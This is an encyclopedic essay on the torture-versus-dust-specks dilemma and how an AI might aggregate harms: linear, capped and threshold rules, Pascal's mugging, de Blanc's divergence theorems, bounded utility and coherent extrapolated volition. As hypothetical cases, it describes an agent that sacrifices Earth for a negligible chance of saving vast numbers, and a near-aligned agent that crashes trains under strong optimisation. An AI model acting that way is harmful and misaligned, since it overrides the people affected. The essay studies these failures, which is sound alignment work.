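# Torture versus dust specks and how an AI should aggregate values across vast populations

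## The dilemma and three rules for adding up harms

Torture versus dust specks is a thought experiment in ethics about whether enough trivial harms can together be worse than one terrible harm. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher on artificial intelligence (AI), published it as *Torture vs. Dust Specks* on the blog Overcoming Bias on 30 October 2007. The reader must choose between torturing one person for fifty years and putting a dust speck in the eye of each of 3^^^3 people, a number far larger than any count of physical things. Anyone who specifies an AI system's goals faces a general form of this choice, because the system's actions may affect a great many people slightly and a few people badly.

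Neither the torture nor the specks will happen to the person choosing. Yudkowsky picked the speck as the least bad thing that can happen to someone. It irritates the eye for a fraction of a second, barely enough to notice, until a blink removes it. Readers soon pointed out that among so many people some would be driving, and a badly timed blink could kill. The original post had only called the specks barely noticeable, but in the discussion under a 2008 post, *The "Intuitions" Behind "Utilitarianism"*, Yudkowsky confirmed that he meant the specks to have no distant consequences, such as car crashes.

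The number uses the up-arrow notation of the computer scientist Donald Knuth. One arrow is ordinary exponentiation, so 3^3 is 27. Two arrows stack the exponents: 3^^3 means 3^(3^3), or 3^27, which is 7,625,597,484,987. Three arrows repeat the two-arrow step, so 3^^^3 is 3^^(3^^3), a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes, each the exponent of the one below. Working down from the top, the first three levels give 3, then 27, then 7,625,597,484,987. The fourth level, with about 7.6 trillion more below it, gives a number of about 3.6 trillion digits, which Yudkowsky estimated would fit on 100 square kilometres of paper.

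A person can decline to answer, and several commenters did, arguing that human judgement never had to cope with such numbers and that nobody needs a verdict. Yudkowsky replied that when a tester finds an input that crashes a program, the program has a flaw even if no user would type that input. The comparison fits software better than people. A machine that chooses by a utility function, a rule that gives better outcomes higher numbers, has to assign a number to each option. The same rule will also settle smaller cases, such as whether to risk one serious injury to spare a million people a short delay.

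Every rule for adding up harms may have some troubling consequence. Peter Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) applies to AI a theorem by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, who showed that every complete ranking of possible populations entails at least one of six troubling conclusions. The theorem does not apply directly to the speck dilemma, because it concerns how many people should exist and how well off they should be, while the dilemma holds the population fixed. Still, given the theorem, it is less surprising that each rule for adding up specks has an awkward consequence.

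### The first answers and the later defences

Yudkowsky ended the post by calling the answer obvious without saying what it was. He told a reader that this was because he expected other people to find a different answer obvious. Most early commenters chose the specks. After 26 comments, the economist Robin Hanson, who wrote for the same blog, said that torture was plainly the right choice, all else equal, and wondered why nobody else had said so, though one commenter protested that two people already had. Yudkowsky then sided with Hanson. After 85 comments, Hanson remarked with some unease that they still seemed to be in a minority. Nobody ran a proper poll, and blog commenters select themselves, so the thread is more useful for its arguments than as evidence of what people think.

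People who chose specks gave different reasons. Some counted the harm of a speck as zero. Others thought that discomfort does not add up across people, or that it does but the total levels off. Yudkowsky asked them whether they would pay a penny to spare all 3^^^3 people their specks. One person who counted the harm as zero said no. Others said yes, and anyone who would pay for the victims' sake accepts that the specks matter at least a little.

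In *The "Intuitions" Behind "Utilitarianism"*, he argued more fully that the value of saving one life does not depend on how many other lives exist elsewhere, so saving three lives is worth three times as much as saving one. He attributed the intuition in favour of the specks to scope insensitivity, the tendency of people's concern to stay flat as numbers grow. In one study he cites, people would pay only 28% more to protect all 57 wilderness areas in Ontario than to protect one. In another, people gave far more towards treating a single sick child than towards treating a group of eight, though the sum needed was the same. These findings are a good reason to distrust a gut feeling about 3^^^3 of anything. They are weaker evidence that specks add up, since someone who sincerely believes that the total levels off would also report no more concern as the numbers grew.

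In March 2026, the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog defended the same answer in *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture*. One argument, close to Yudkowsky's, is that the badness of an irritated eye should not depend on whether strangers in distant galaxies have specks in theirs. Another, repeated in a follow-up, *Comments on Torture vs. Dust Specks*, is that intuitions about principles deserve more trust than intuitions about cases. If people judge cases correctly nine times in ten, a true principle that covers a hundred cases will look wrong in about ten of them, so one case where it looks wrong is weak evidence against it. That seems right, but "no number of trivial harms outweighs an extreme one" is also a principle that covers many cases, and the argument does not show which of two conflicting principles to give up.

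The best reply came from Elif, a commenter on the 2026 essay. Elif wrote that suffering exists only in someone's mind, and that a trillion specks in a trillion eyes never combine into one large pain that anybody feels. If nobody experiences a catastrophe, it is hard to see where the catastrophe is. Another commenter answered that most people would call the painless death of all life on Earth a catastrophe, though nobody would feel it. Taken strictly, Elif's argument also implies that a thousand tortures are no worse than one, because nobody feels all thousand. Elif avoids this by allowing pains of the same severity to be added together, but the argument then depends on a claim about severity rather than on the separateness of persons.

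### One example under each rule

To compare the rules, let a speck be 1 unit of harm and the torture 10^15 units. *How bad is the torture option?*, a reader's comment on the original post, reached a similar figure by assuming ten moments of awareness a second and treating a moment of torture as 524,288 times worse than a speck. However, it counted about 1.5 billion moments in fifty years, which is the number of seconds. At ten moments a second, the total is closer to 8 × 10^15. The verdicts below would be the same with either figure.

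| Rule | Harm from specks in N eyes | Specks outweigh the torture when | Choice at 3^^^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | N | N is above 10^15 | Torture |
| Logarithmic | log N (base 3) | N is above 3^(10^15) | Torture |
| Cap on what specks can do | Never more than 10^12 | Never | Specks |
| Cap on the utility of the total | N, before the cap | N is above 10^15 | Torture |
| Threshold | 0 | Never | Specks |

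Linear aggregation means adding up harms so that harming twice as many people equally is twice as bad. Its crossing point, above which the specks are worse than the torture, is 10^15 people, more than 100,000 times the Earth's present population. Under the linear rule too, then, specks are the better choice for everyone now alive and for the trillion people in Elif's example. The two camps disagree only about populations much larger than any that has existed.

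Many people feel that the total should grow more and more slowly as victims are added. A base-3 logarithm slows the growth drastically, since each tripling of the number of victims adds only one unit, but it still does not change the answer. The base-3 logarithm of 3^^^3 is a tower of 7,625,597,484,986 threes, only one fewer than before. Bringing the specks below 10^15 units would require taking the logarithm 7,625,597,484,984 times. Yudkowsky said in the original thread that any curve flat enough to make the specks the better choice has to be effectively flat.

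### Two ways to set a limit

A bounded total barely changes once it nears its limit, but the rule's choice depends on what the designer bounds. One option is to cap the total harm from specks. Suppose specks count in full at first and then taper off, so that their total never exceeds 10^12 units. If the torture counts as 10^15 units, it is at least a thousand times worse than any number of specks, so the rule chooses specks no matter how many people get them.

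One could defend such a cap by counting exact duplicates only once. A commenter observed that among 3^^^3 people, almost everyone must be an identical copy of someone else. But this cap would still be too high, because fifty independent yes-or-no differences already allow more than 10^15 distinct people, and the harm to them alone would outweigh the torture. Defenders of a lower cap therefore have to argue for it as a direct claim about value.

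Caps also give odd results when applied to serious harms. Another commenter offered the formula 10T/(T + 1) + S/(S + 1) for the badness of T tortures and S specks. The first torture adds 5 and all the specks together add less than 1, as intended. But the second torture adds only 1.67, and the third 0.83. If two people are already being tortured, the formula rates torturing a third as less bad than 3^^^3 specks.

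The other option is to add up all the harm linearly and cap the utility of the result. An example is U = -B(1 - exp(-H/B)), where H is total harm and B is the limit. As H grows, U falls towards -B but never passes it. This is bounded utility in the sense common in decision theory, and it does not change the verdict on the dilemma, because more harm always means lower utility. With B at 10^15, the torture scores about -0.63B and the specks score almost exactly -B, so the agent chooses torture. An early critic told Hanson that rational utility functions must have bounds and that harms therefore cannot add. The second claim does not follow, because this function is bounded and still ranks outcomes known with certainty exactly as the sum does.

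The linear rule and the bounded function treat risk differently. Given a choice between a certain harm of size B and a coin flip between no harm and 2B, the linear rule ranks the two equally. The bounded function ranks the coin flip higher, at an expected -0.43B against -0.63B. Such a bound is a common answer to Pascal's mugging, the problem of an agent whose choices are determined by a tiny probability of an enormous finite stake. Even without risk, the bound can cause a practical problem. If B is only 10^12, the two options differ by so little that ordinary computer arithmetic returns -B for both, and an agent that should have a strict preference would see a tie.

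### Harms too small to count

A threshold rule gives no weight to harms below a set size. If a speck is below that size, 3^^^3 specks also have zero weight, and the agent chooses the specks however many people get one.

The difficulty comes with repetition. Suppose an agent makes a billion decisions, each of which puts one speck in the eye of the same people. Every decision scores zero, so the agent records no harm in total. Yet over fifty years each person gets a speck about every 1.6 seconds, which would ruin most waking hours. A commenter in 2007 considered 10^17 repetitions and concluded that everyone would end up blind.

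Several people answered that the original question describes a single choice. Specks in one eye plausibly compound, so that the first does no harm and the millionth is torment, in which case ignoring the first is not a contradiction. This is a fair defence of the verdict, but it doesn't make the rule suitable for a machine that makes many decisions. The designer would have to apply the threshold to each person's accumulated harm, past and future, including specks from other agents, and the machine would have to track that total for everyone it affects.

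In a 2011 rerun of the debate, *[SEQ RERUN] Torture vs. Dust Specks*, one reader defended a threshold on the level of pain, saying that people at pain level 1 had not reached the point where he cared. Another reader had offered an argument against ignoring small changes. Suppose a trillion people have pain levels running in steps of one unit from 0 to 999,999,999,999, and Alice is also at 0. Either each of the trillion gets one more unit, or Alice alone goes from 0 to a trillion. Both choices produce the same set of pain levels, with different people at each level. Anyone who thinks it does not matter who suffers must therefore call the two equally bad, so the small additions cannot all count for nothing. The first reader replied that he would still choose the specks if everyone started at zero. This is consistent with the argument, because one more unit each would then leave everyone below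 his threshold.

A milder version of the threshold rule counts the specks but ranks them below severe harms. Each outcome gets a pair of numbers, severe harm first, and the agent compares the second numbers only when the first are equal. The rule is mathematically consistent, but Yudkowsky objected that the lower tier would never affect a decision. He borrowed an illustration from the computer scientist Peter Norvig. If Isaac Asimov's fictional robots gave strict priority to their First Law, against harming humans, the other two laws would never affect their behaviour, because some minute First Law consideration would always settle the matter. This objection is strong for an AI acting under uncertainty, where almost any action slightly changes the chance of a severe harm, but it doesn't apply to the dilemma itself, where both outcomes are certain.

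### The chain from torture to specks

The most influential argument for choosing torture starts by comparing one person tortured for fifty years with a googol people (10^100) tortured for fifty years less one second. Nearly everyone says that torturing the googol people is worse. The next step shortens the torture slightly again and multiplies the victims again, and so on until each victim suffers only a dust speck. If each stage is worse than the one before, the specks at the end are worse than the torture at the start. The argument does not assume that harms add linearly.

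Bentham's Bulldog reduces this to two premises. The first, Replacement, is that it is worse to inflict a slightly milder pain on 100,000 times as many people. The second, Transitivity, is that if one outcome is worse than a second, and the second is worse than a third, then the first is worse than the third. If each step reduces each victim's pain by a thousandth, it takes about 34,500 steps to get from 10^15 units of pain down to 1. The last step leaves roughly 10^172,600 people with specks, which is still a negligible number next to 3^^^3.

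Giving up transitivity means accepting preferences that run in a circle. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a penny for each swap and end up holding what they started with, three cents poorer. Technical fixes can block these trades, but Bentham's Bulldog notes that they make a choice depend on how the person got their current option or on what offers will follow. The philosopher Theron Pummer has argued that rejecting transitivity would not even remove the odd, sharp jump between two nearly identical pains.

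So most people who choose the specks should reject Replacement. Elif did, with a theory that pain comes in five levels, from ignorable to annihilating, and that any amount of a higher level takes priority over any amount of a lower one. The theory draws support from physiology, since different nerve fibres and brain circuits handle a light touch and an agonising burn. Another commenter asked Elif to suppose that the pain of being in 53 °C water moves from the fourth level to the fifth after a minute. Would Elif rather spare one person a 10^-100 chance of 60.1 seconds in it, or spare eight billion people a certain 59.9 seconds? The theory favours sparing the one person. Elif replied, "Still thinking about it." Elif also held that two pains nobody can tell apart belong to the same level, which seems to be a problem for the theory, because a chain of imperceptible steps would then never reach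 a boundary.

One can deny Replacement without any jump in the scale of pain by multiplying the severity of a harm by the number of victims, but counting at most 10^12 victims. Specks can then never add up to more than 10^12 units. The first three steps of the chain still make things worse, as they should, and bring the number of victims to 10^15. From the fourth step on, extra victims add nothing, so the slight relief counts as an improvement. The rule therefore ranks 10^20 people in near-maximal agony as better than 10^15 people in slightly worse agony. Capping the count avoids an unexplained line between pains, but it makes the scale of an atrocity irrelevant above the cap, which many defenders of the specks would like even less.

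### Headaches and a one-in-a-million risk

The philosopher Alastair Norcross built a shorter chain out of ordinary events, which Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) discuss in *Quantifying Harm*, a formal account of harm meant partly for AI systems. They define harm as a shortfall from a default level of utility, and then ask how to combine it across people. Norcross compares one premature death, 5,000,000 moderate headaches, and 5,000,000 people each running a one-in-a-million risk of death. He claims that most people think the death is worse than the headaches, however many headaches there are. They think the 5,000,000 risks are worse than the single death, which fits the expected toll of five deaths. But if 5,000,000 people with headaches each drive out to get pills, at a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal crash, the headaches seem worse than the risk, so the three judgements form a circle.

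Beckers and colleagues deny that there is a circle, because the risk appears in two different stories. In one, a poisonous gas threatens a city, and people overweight the unfamiliar danger, so the risk looks worse than a death. In the other, people are driving, which experience has taught them to treat as safe, so they round the risk to zero. Because people weight the same probability differently, the two risks carry different amounts of harm. This is plausible as psychology but harder to accept as guidance for a designer, since rounding one in a million to zero is itself a threshold rule, and five of the drivers can still be expected to die.

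They also suggest a rule that respects the feeling that one person should not bear everything. It sums the harms and adds a fixed penalty whenever an identifiable group, which may be a single person, suffers disproportionately. If the penalty is large enough, the rule always favors a policy that singles nobody out. A designer could pick a large enough penalty for a city of 5,000,000, but to choose the specks in Yudkowsky's dilemma, the penalty for singling out one person would have to be about as large as 3^^^3.

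## Mathematical results on tiny chances of vast stakes

Outside the dust-speck dilemma, a machine has only probabilities, which create a problem for linear aggregation that Yudkowsky described in the same month, in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger asks for five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. (The fourth arrow repeats the three-arrow step, so 3^^^^3 is 3^^^(3^^^3).) The stranger is almost certainly lying, but an agent that multiplies lives by probabilities will pay unless it gives the threat a probability of roughly 1 in 3^^^^3 or less.

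Under Solomonoff induction, the probability of the stranger's story is nowhere near that small. This idealised method of prediction treats every hypothesis as a computer program and gives a program of n bits a starting probability of about 2^-n, so a 20-bit hypothesis starts at about one in a million. A very short program can compute 3^^^^3. Suppose the stranger's story takes 1,000 bits, which puts its probability at about 10^-301. Adding another arrow might take 3 more bits and make the story eight times less probable, while multiplying the number of victims by a vastly larger factor. The stakes of a hypothesis can therefore grow far faster than its probability shrinks.

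The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) retold the story in *Pascal's mugging* with smaller numbers. In his version, Pascal gives odds of one in 10 quadrillion that the mugger will deliver 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for a wallet worth one happy day. The expected gain is nearly 100 days, so Pascal hands over the wallet. Yudkowsky later objected that these numbers are too small to make the point, since one can reasonably put the odds that a stranger has such powers below one in 10^18. A low enough probability can offset even a promise of a googol lives, because any story longer than 332 bits has a probability below 10^-100. For a googolplex of lives (10 to the power of a googol), the story would have to be about a googol bits long, far longer than any stranger's story.

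One reader replied that paying might just as easily cause the deaths, so the two possibilities cancel. But they cancel only if their probabilities are exactly equal, and people carry out their threats somewhat more often than they do the opposite. Even a difference of 10^-1000, multiplied by 3^^^^3, outweighs everything on Earth.

Yudkowsky thought the problem was worse for an AI than for a person. A person would laugh, conclude that the mugger was "just a philosopher out for a fast buck", and walk on. A programmed agent has no separate common sense to check its calculation against. As he put it, "An AI is its code." If the code combines Solomonoff induction with a linear count of lives, the agent could sacrifice Earth for a negligible chance of saving 3^^^^3 people and see no error. It would not need a mugger either, because it would consider such hypotheses by itself. This argument applies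 to a machine that chooses by such a calculation. It is much weaker as a prediction about a system trained on human writing, which may have learned to dismiss the mugger as a person would.

Yudkowsky could not say what rule he was following when he laughed. He considered a rule that assigns lower probabilities to hypotheses that require more computing time and memory. But an agent with that rule might conclude that the galaxies are lights on a painted backdrop, because simulating a backdrop takes less computation.

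### De Blanc's theorems

Peter de Blanc (2007), a mathematician who had discussed the problem with Yudkowsky the year before, showed that it extends beyond a single bad payment. In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, an agent feeds a number into an unknown environment and gets a number back. It has tried finitely many inputs and is considering a new one, k. De Blanc assumes that the agent gives a positive probability to every computable environment that fits its data. Each probability must be at least as large as some positive computable function of the position of the environment's program in a list of all programs. Utility depends on the environment's output, and the size of the utility must be at least that of some computable function with no upper limit.

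The proof uses a relative of the Busy Beaver numbers from computability theory. Let M(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs returns on input k. No computable function f can stay above M. If one did, we could write a program that computes its own position p in the list and returns f(p) + 1. M(p) would then be at least f(p) + 1, which contradicts the assumption that f stays above M. So M exceeds every computable function at infinitely many values of n.

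For each program in the list, de Blanc builds a hypothesis that reproduces all the agent's data and, on input k, gives an outcome whose utility is at least as large as the number that program returns. Among these hypotheses, utility can grow as fast as M, while 1 divided by the probability grows no faster than a computable function. Probability times utility therefore has an absolute value of at least 1 for infinitely many of them, and a sum with infinitely many such terms does not converge. If utility is bounded, the sum always converges because the probabilities add up to 1. For such an agent, a computable utility function therefore has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded.

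The theorem shows that the agent has no expected utilities to compare, for paying the mugger or for any other action. This goes beyond the mugging, which suggested only that the agent would choose badly. A real machine that added up only part of the sum would get a number, but the action that looked best could depend on where the machine stopped.

In 2009, *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* extended the result to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly. If the agent's utility has no computable upper limit, the expected utility of every policy is either undefined or infinite. If there is no lower limit either, expected utility is always undefined. The proof assumes that utility depends only on the agent's perceptions, which de Blanc considered questionable, since people care about their families and not just about seeing them. An agent that counts specks in strangers' eyes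 cares about things it will never perceive, so the theorem does not strictly cover it, though de Blanc thought the argument might extend to some such agents. The other ways he listed to avoid the result were an uncomputable utility function, a smaller set of hypotheses and, perhaps simplest, a bounded utility function.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent that maximises reward under a Solomonoff-style prior, to other utility functions. The utility function must be continuous, meaning that two histories which agree for long enough must have nearly equal utility. This requirement implicitly bounds utility. Without continuity, there may be no best policy. For example, if an agent gets a reward of 1 - 1/t for pressing a button once, at time t, it always does better by waiting one more step.

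Continuity implies that utility is bounded, although Wyeth and Hutter do not spell this out. Suppose utility had no upper limit. There are only finitely many possible first steps, so at least one of them must begin histories of arbitrarily high utility. The same is then true of the second step, the third and so on. Following these steps forever gives a single history with a finite utility, yet histories of arbitrarily high utility agree with it for as long as one likes, which continuity forbids. A bounded utility need not be continuous, since the button example is discontinuous even though its reward never exceeds 1. A designer who adopts this framework therefore gets a bounded utility for technical reasons, without any ethical argument that extra victims should count for less.

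### Penalising leverage

One repair changes the probabilities and keeps the utility function. Robin Hanson suggested that among N people, only a few can be in a position to decide the fate of all N, so the prior probability of being one of them should shrink in proportion to 1/N. If that probability is c/N, the expected number of lives at stake is c, whatever N is. If c is one in a million, the mugger's offer is worth a millionth of a life whether he names a googolplex or 3^^^^3, which is too little to justify paying him five dollars. De Blanc's theorem does not apply to this penalty because probabilities that fall with the stakes can drop below every computable limit.

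In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky found that a leverage penalty alone isn't enough. If the probability of saving N people is exactly 1/N, the mugger is selling one expected life for five dollars. The customer can then offer a penny to save 1/500 as many people and still get one expected life. Adding up infinitely many such offers also gives an infinite total. The prior therefore needs the usual complexity penalty as well.

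His main objection was that the agent may refuse to believe strong evidence. Suppose the mugger tears a fiery hole in the sky. To overcome odds of one in a googolplex, the agent would need roughly a googol bits of evidence, far more than human eyes could supply at about a megabit a second. So the agent still insists that it can't possibly save a googolplex of people. Worse, suppose a colleague finds simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the telescope data, but imply that humanity's descendants could create a googolplex of people. The agent has to reject the equations because they would make present-day humans too important.

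Yudkowsky then noticed that the agent might still act sensibly. If the hole in the sky is a billion times more likely when the mugger is honest, the probability rises from 1/N to a billion/N, and the expected benefit rises to a billion lives. The agent therefore pays, though it remains almost certain that the mugger is lying. Yudkowsky found this reasoning suspicious and "overly clever", but knew of no better prior than one that penalises both leverage and complexity. He added that an agent that finds strong evidence for something it had thought absurdly improbable should reconsider its prior instead of mechanically updating. He admitted that this part was underspecified, and later changed his description of the problem from "semi-open" to "wide-open".

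The penalty also changes what a linear agent does when somebody tells it that it faces the dust-speck dilemma. Suppose it believes the torture is real but starts with a probability of 1/3^^^3 that its choice affects 3^^^3 people. The expected harm from the specks is then 1 unit, against 10^15 for the torture, so it chooses the specks. It would switch to torture only after seeing evidence that favors the claim about 3^^^3 people by about 10^15 to one, or 50 bits. This is a strange reason to choose the specks, since it has nothing to do with how bad they are.

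### What a bound costs under risk

If total utility is bounded by B, the agent gives in to the mugger only if the probability times B exceeds the utility it would lose. With B at 10^15 units and a probability of 10^-30, the agent will give up at most 10^-15 units. If the probability is one in a billion, however, it will give up as much as a million units. A higher bound increases the most a mugger can extract at any given probability.

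The drawback of bounding utility is that the agent becomes nearly indifferent to further disasters when its utility is close to the limit. Under the exponential formula from the previous section, raising total harm from 10B to 20B lowers utility by only about 0.000045 of B. This can make the agent reckless. Suppose it faces a certain harm of 10B and can take a gamble that will either remove all the harm or double it. It accepts if the chance of success is better than about 1 in 22,000, whereas a linear agent would require at least even odds.

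### Where to cut off small probabilities

Kaj Sotala (2015), in *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, looked for a principled cutoff. He argued that expected utility makes sense as a policy because gains and losses average out over many decisions. Suppose a deal offers a 10^-21 chance of 10^100 happy lives. A person who accepted one such deal every second for 60 years would make about 1.9 billion deals and still have a 99.9999999998% chance that none would succeed. Sotala proposed ignoring any probability so small that one would expect the event less than once in a lifetime of such deals.

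He conceded that this cutoff is too high, because it would lead most people to stop wearing seat belts. One commenter imagined a lottery in which 10,000 people each receive a dollar, except for one who must pay $20,000. Anyone who ignores risks of one in 10,000 would accept this lottery, and if all of them did, the group would lose about $10,000. A lower cutoff avoids these results, but the only obvious reason to choose it is that it gives the answers people want.

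Deciding how to group risks is the harder problem. The same commenter supposed that an unhealthy diet adds a one-in-a-million risk of each of a million diseases. Each risk is negligible on its own, but if they are independent, the chance of getting at least one disease is 63%. The decision then depends on how the agent groups the risks, and it is dangerous to leave that to a machine's internal categories. Sotala was also unsure whether to count a person's lifetime or the whole species'. For software that runs as millions of copies, the answer could change the cutoff by a factor of millions.

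### The dispute over following such gambles

Some philosophers think an agent should take these gambles. Hayden Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, uses "fanaticism" for the view that, however small a probability and however good a sure thing, there is some finite prize large enough that a gamble offering it at that probability is better than the sure thing. In one of his examples, an agent can spend $2,000 either on bednets that will certainly save one life or on physics research with a minuscule chance of creating infinitely many blissful lives.

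His opening argument comes from Nicholas Beckstead, who developed it with Teruji Thomas, and it resembles the chain from torture to specks. Saving 10^10 lives with probability 0.999999 seems better than saving one life for certain. Saving vastly more lives with probability 0.999999 squared seems better still. After about 230 million such steps, the probability is below 10^-100, and if every step was an improvement, the last gamble is better than the sure thing. An opponent has to say that at some point no prize, however large, makes up for losing a millionth of the remaining probability. Wilkinson admits that this may seem a minor drawback.

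He considers his other arguments stronger. One of them assumes that multiplying every prize by the same factor should not change which gamble is better. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper, someone who accepts this and rejects fanaticism must sometimes prefer a chance at a value of 0.0000001 to an almost identical chance at a vast prize. Another updates the philosopher Derek Parfit's Egyptology objection. If total value approaches a limit, the worth of a gamble today can depend on how many happy people lived in ancient Egypt, because their happiness has already brought the total closer to the limit. The exponential formula avoids this problem as long as outcomes contain only harms, since past harm then shrinks all later differences by the same factor. But that formula puts no limit on how good things can get, and a smooth function with limits on both sides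 cannot avoid the problem.

Wilkinson also distrusts the intuition against fanaticism, because people handle small probabilities badly. In one study he cites, many respondents judged an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm to be no worse than one with no risk. This is good evidence against rounding 1% to zero, but we can't infer much from it about a probability as small as 10^-100.

In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson defends the Egyptology objection against two critics. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, by Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), describes a 2025 paper by Bottomley and Williamson as a direct rebuttal of Wilkinson's case. A summary of Christian Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism* describes a middle position called permissivism, in which preferences are incomplete and neither require nor rule out gambles on tiny chances of vast stakes. A machine with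 incomplete preferences would need another rule to decide whether to take such a gamble.

Unbounded utilities have problems too, which the AI researcher Paul Christiano set out in *impossibility results for unbounded utilities* (2022). In one example, each prize in an endless series is more than twice as good as the last, and a lottery gives a 1/2 chance of nothing, a 1/4 chance of the first prize, a 1/8 chance of the second, and so on. A second lottery replaces "nothing" with a coin flip between nothing and the first prize, and replaces each prize with a coin flip between nothing and the next prize. Every replacement is an improvement, so the second lottery should be better. But both lotteries give each outcome the same overall probability, so the lottery would be better than itself. If outcomes can be arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good, a similar regrouping makes one lottery both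 better and worse than nothing.

Christiano thinks the easiest way out is to reject unbounded utilities, though he grants that people can't simply choose what they care about. For someone committed to unbounded utilities, he finds it most appealing to take the drastic step of no longer representing uncertainty with probabilities. Several commenters preferred to rule out lotteries with infinitely many outcomes. This restriction would also protect Wilkinson's position, since his gambles need only finitely many outcomes. But an agent that uses Solomonoff induction cannot adopt it because, as another commenter pointed out, the agent's prior has to give some weight to a computable game with exactly these prizes.

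### Bounded values under strong optimisation

Expected utilities are well defined when utility is bounded, but they can still be wrong. Cross and colleagues study an agent whose values lie between 0 and 1 and match human values almost everywhere. In their example, an agent controls two railway switches as two trains approach a junction.

| Final state | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
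| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent is wrong about one state in four, and it will try hardest to bring about that state. Suppose it picks each state with probability proportional to e^(kV), where V is the agent's value and k is the strength of optimisation. At k = 0 it chooses at random, and the expected human value is 0.5. At k = 10 the expected human value falls to 0.26. At k = 50 the agent almost always crashes the trains, and the expected human value is 0.006.

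For a finite world in which humans rate no state as perfect, Cross and colleagues prove that an error in a single state is enough to allow such a catastrophe. A world of twenty on-off switches has 1,048,576 states, and training would have to get every one right. In a continuous world, catastrophic value functions exist however strict the test is, because a narrow spike of value at the worst state can always go undetected.

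They find a similar problem when the agent values all the right things but trades them off at the wrong rate. A restaurant agent that values both the number of meals and customers' satisfaction may give up satisfaction completely to serve more meals. Weighing the number of victims against the severity of their suffering is a similar trade-off, so a designer who includes both could still get a terrible result if the rate is wrong.

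These theorems show that catastrophic value functions can pass the tests, but they don't show that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this and call the spike in their proof unnatural. They still favour designs that limit optimisation, such as the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantilizer picks at random from the best-rated fraction q of actions instead of always taking the top one. If one of the 1,048,576 switch settings is wrongly rated best, a maximiser chooses it every time, while a quantilizer with q at 1% chooses it about once in 10,000 decisions. This protection depends on errors being rare. If 1% of the settings were disasters that the agent rated above everything else, the same quantilizer would choose a disaster every time.

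## Combining the preferences of many people

A designer who distrusts all of these rules might avoid choosing one and have the machine work out what people want and do that. The best-known plan of this kind is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which Yudkowsky proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) as the first goal for a superintelligence. The machine would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, and it would act where those predicted wishes agree. For example, if someone asks for box A because they think it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, the machine would count them as wanting box B.

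### How CEV weighs agreement

Better-informed people may still disagree. In CEV, agreement on a wish grows as more people share it and as they hold it more strongly, and it shrinks as more people actively oppose it. Muddled wishes count for less. For example, a person might refuse a banana if they got one and complain if they didn't. In Yudkowsky's example, a strong, unmuddled preference of 10% of humanity might counter a minor, muddled preference of 60%. If preferences were added up by strength, each member of the 10% would have to count six times as much as each member of the 60% to balance them. He gives no formula for combining numbers and strength, and no common scale for measuring strength.

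Blocking an action should also need less agreement than taking one. Suppose our distant future selves will probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. If people's wishes are too chaotic to predict, the AI should ask a programmer or shut down safely rather than guess. Later in the same paper he made these rules optional, because a system that always requires compromise might never replace a bad first design.

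CEV counts only the humans alive when it runs, so it doesn't count the 3^^^3 people in the dilemma. They matter only as far as living people, once better informed, would care about them. Those living people might agree with Yudkowsky or with Elif, and the paper doesn't explain how to weigh many weak wishes against one strong one. The rule about blocking doesn't help much, since either the torture or the specks could be seen as the thing to block. If the AI shuts down for lack of agreement, whichever harm was already coming will happen.

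### Who gets counted

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later reference article on the proposal, defends counting only living humans. It argues that if people ought to care about animals, their better-informed selves will realise this, whereas giving animals a vote from the start could lock in a mistake. Animals' extrapolated wishes might also be very strange. Finally, "everyone alive now" is a simple boundary that people might accept without a political fight. A reader replied that this boundary is not obviously simpler than the alternatives, such as every human who has ever lived or every creature whose wishes a machine could extrapolate.

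Critics of this boundary compare it to a version of CEV that counts only men, or only the head of the company that builds the AI. Everyone else would then matter only as much as the people inside the boundary cared about them. Animals and digital minds would be in that position under CEV, and factory farming suggests that humans might not care enough. Yudkowsky conceded that a selfish majority could vote to let anyone create innocent minds and torture them, since the rule would not harm the voters. Arbital suggests letting the system's builders veto such a result, which protects the victims only if the builders are kinder than the majority.

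Counting digital minds directly would bring the dilemma back. If there were 125,000 of them for each living human, the population would reach 10^15, the linear rule's crossing point. Counting them would also reward anyone who made copies of minds that shared their preferences.

### Bargaining with people who want to do harm

Arbital borrows a "parliamentary model" from Bostrom, who had suggested it for a person unsure which moral theory is right. Here it is meant to let a minority with strong feelings protect itself. Each human gets a delegate, and the delegates negotiate over what the AI will do. They bargain as if one randomly drawn vote would decide the matter if talks failed. A small group of vegans could then give up influence on other issues in return for protecting animals.

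In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Thomas Cederborg showed that this arrangement rewards people who want to hurt others. Yudkowsky added a note to the Arbital article in 2023 agreeing and crediting him. In the note's example, 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else. The other 99% value that hell at -100 and the future they would create themselves at +1. If a random draw picks a dictator, the expected value for the majority is 0.01 × (-100) + 0.99 × 1 = -0.01. An empty future is worth 0 to them, so they do better by giving the 1% all the resources in return for a promise not to build hell.

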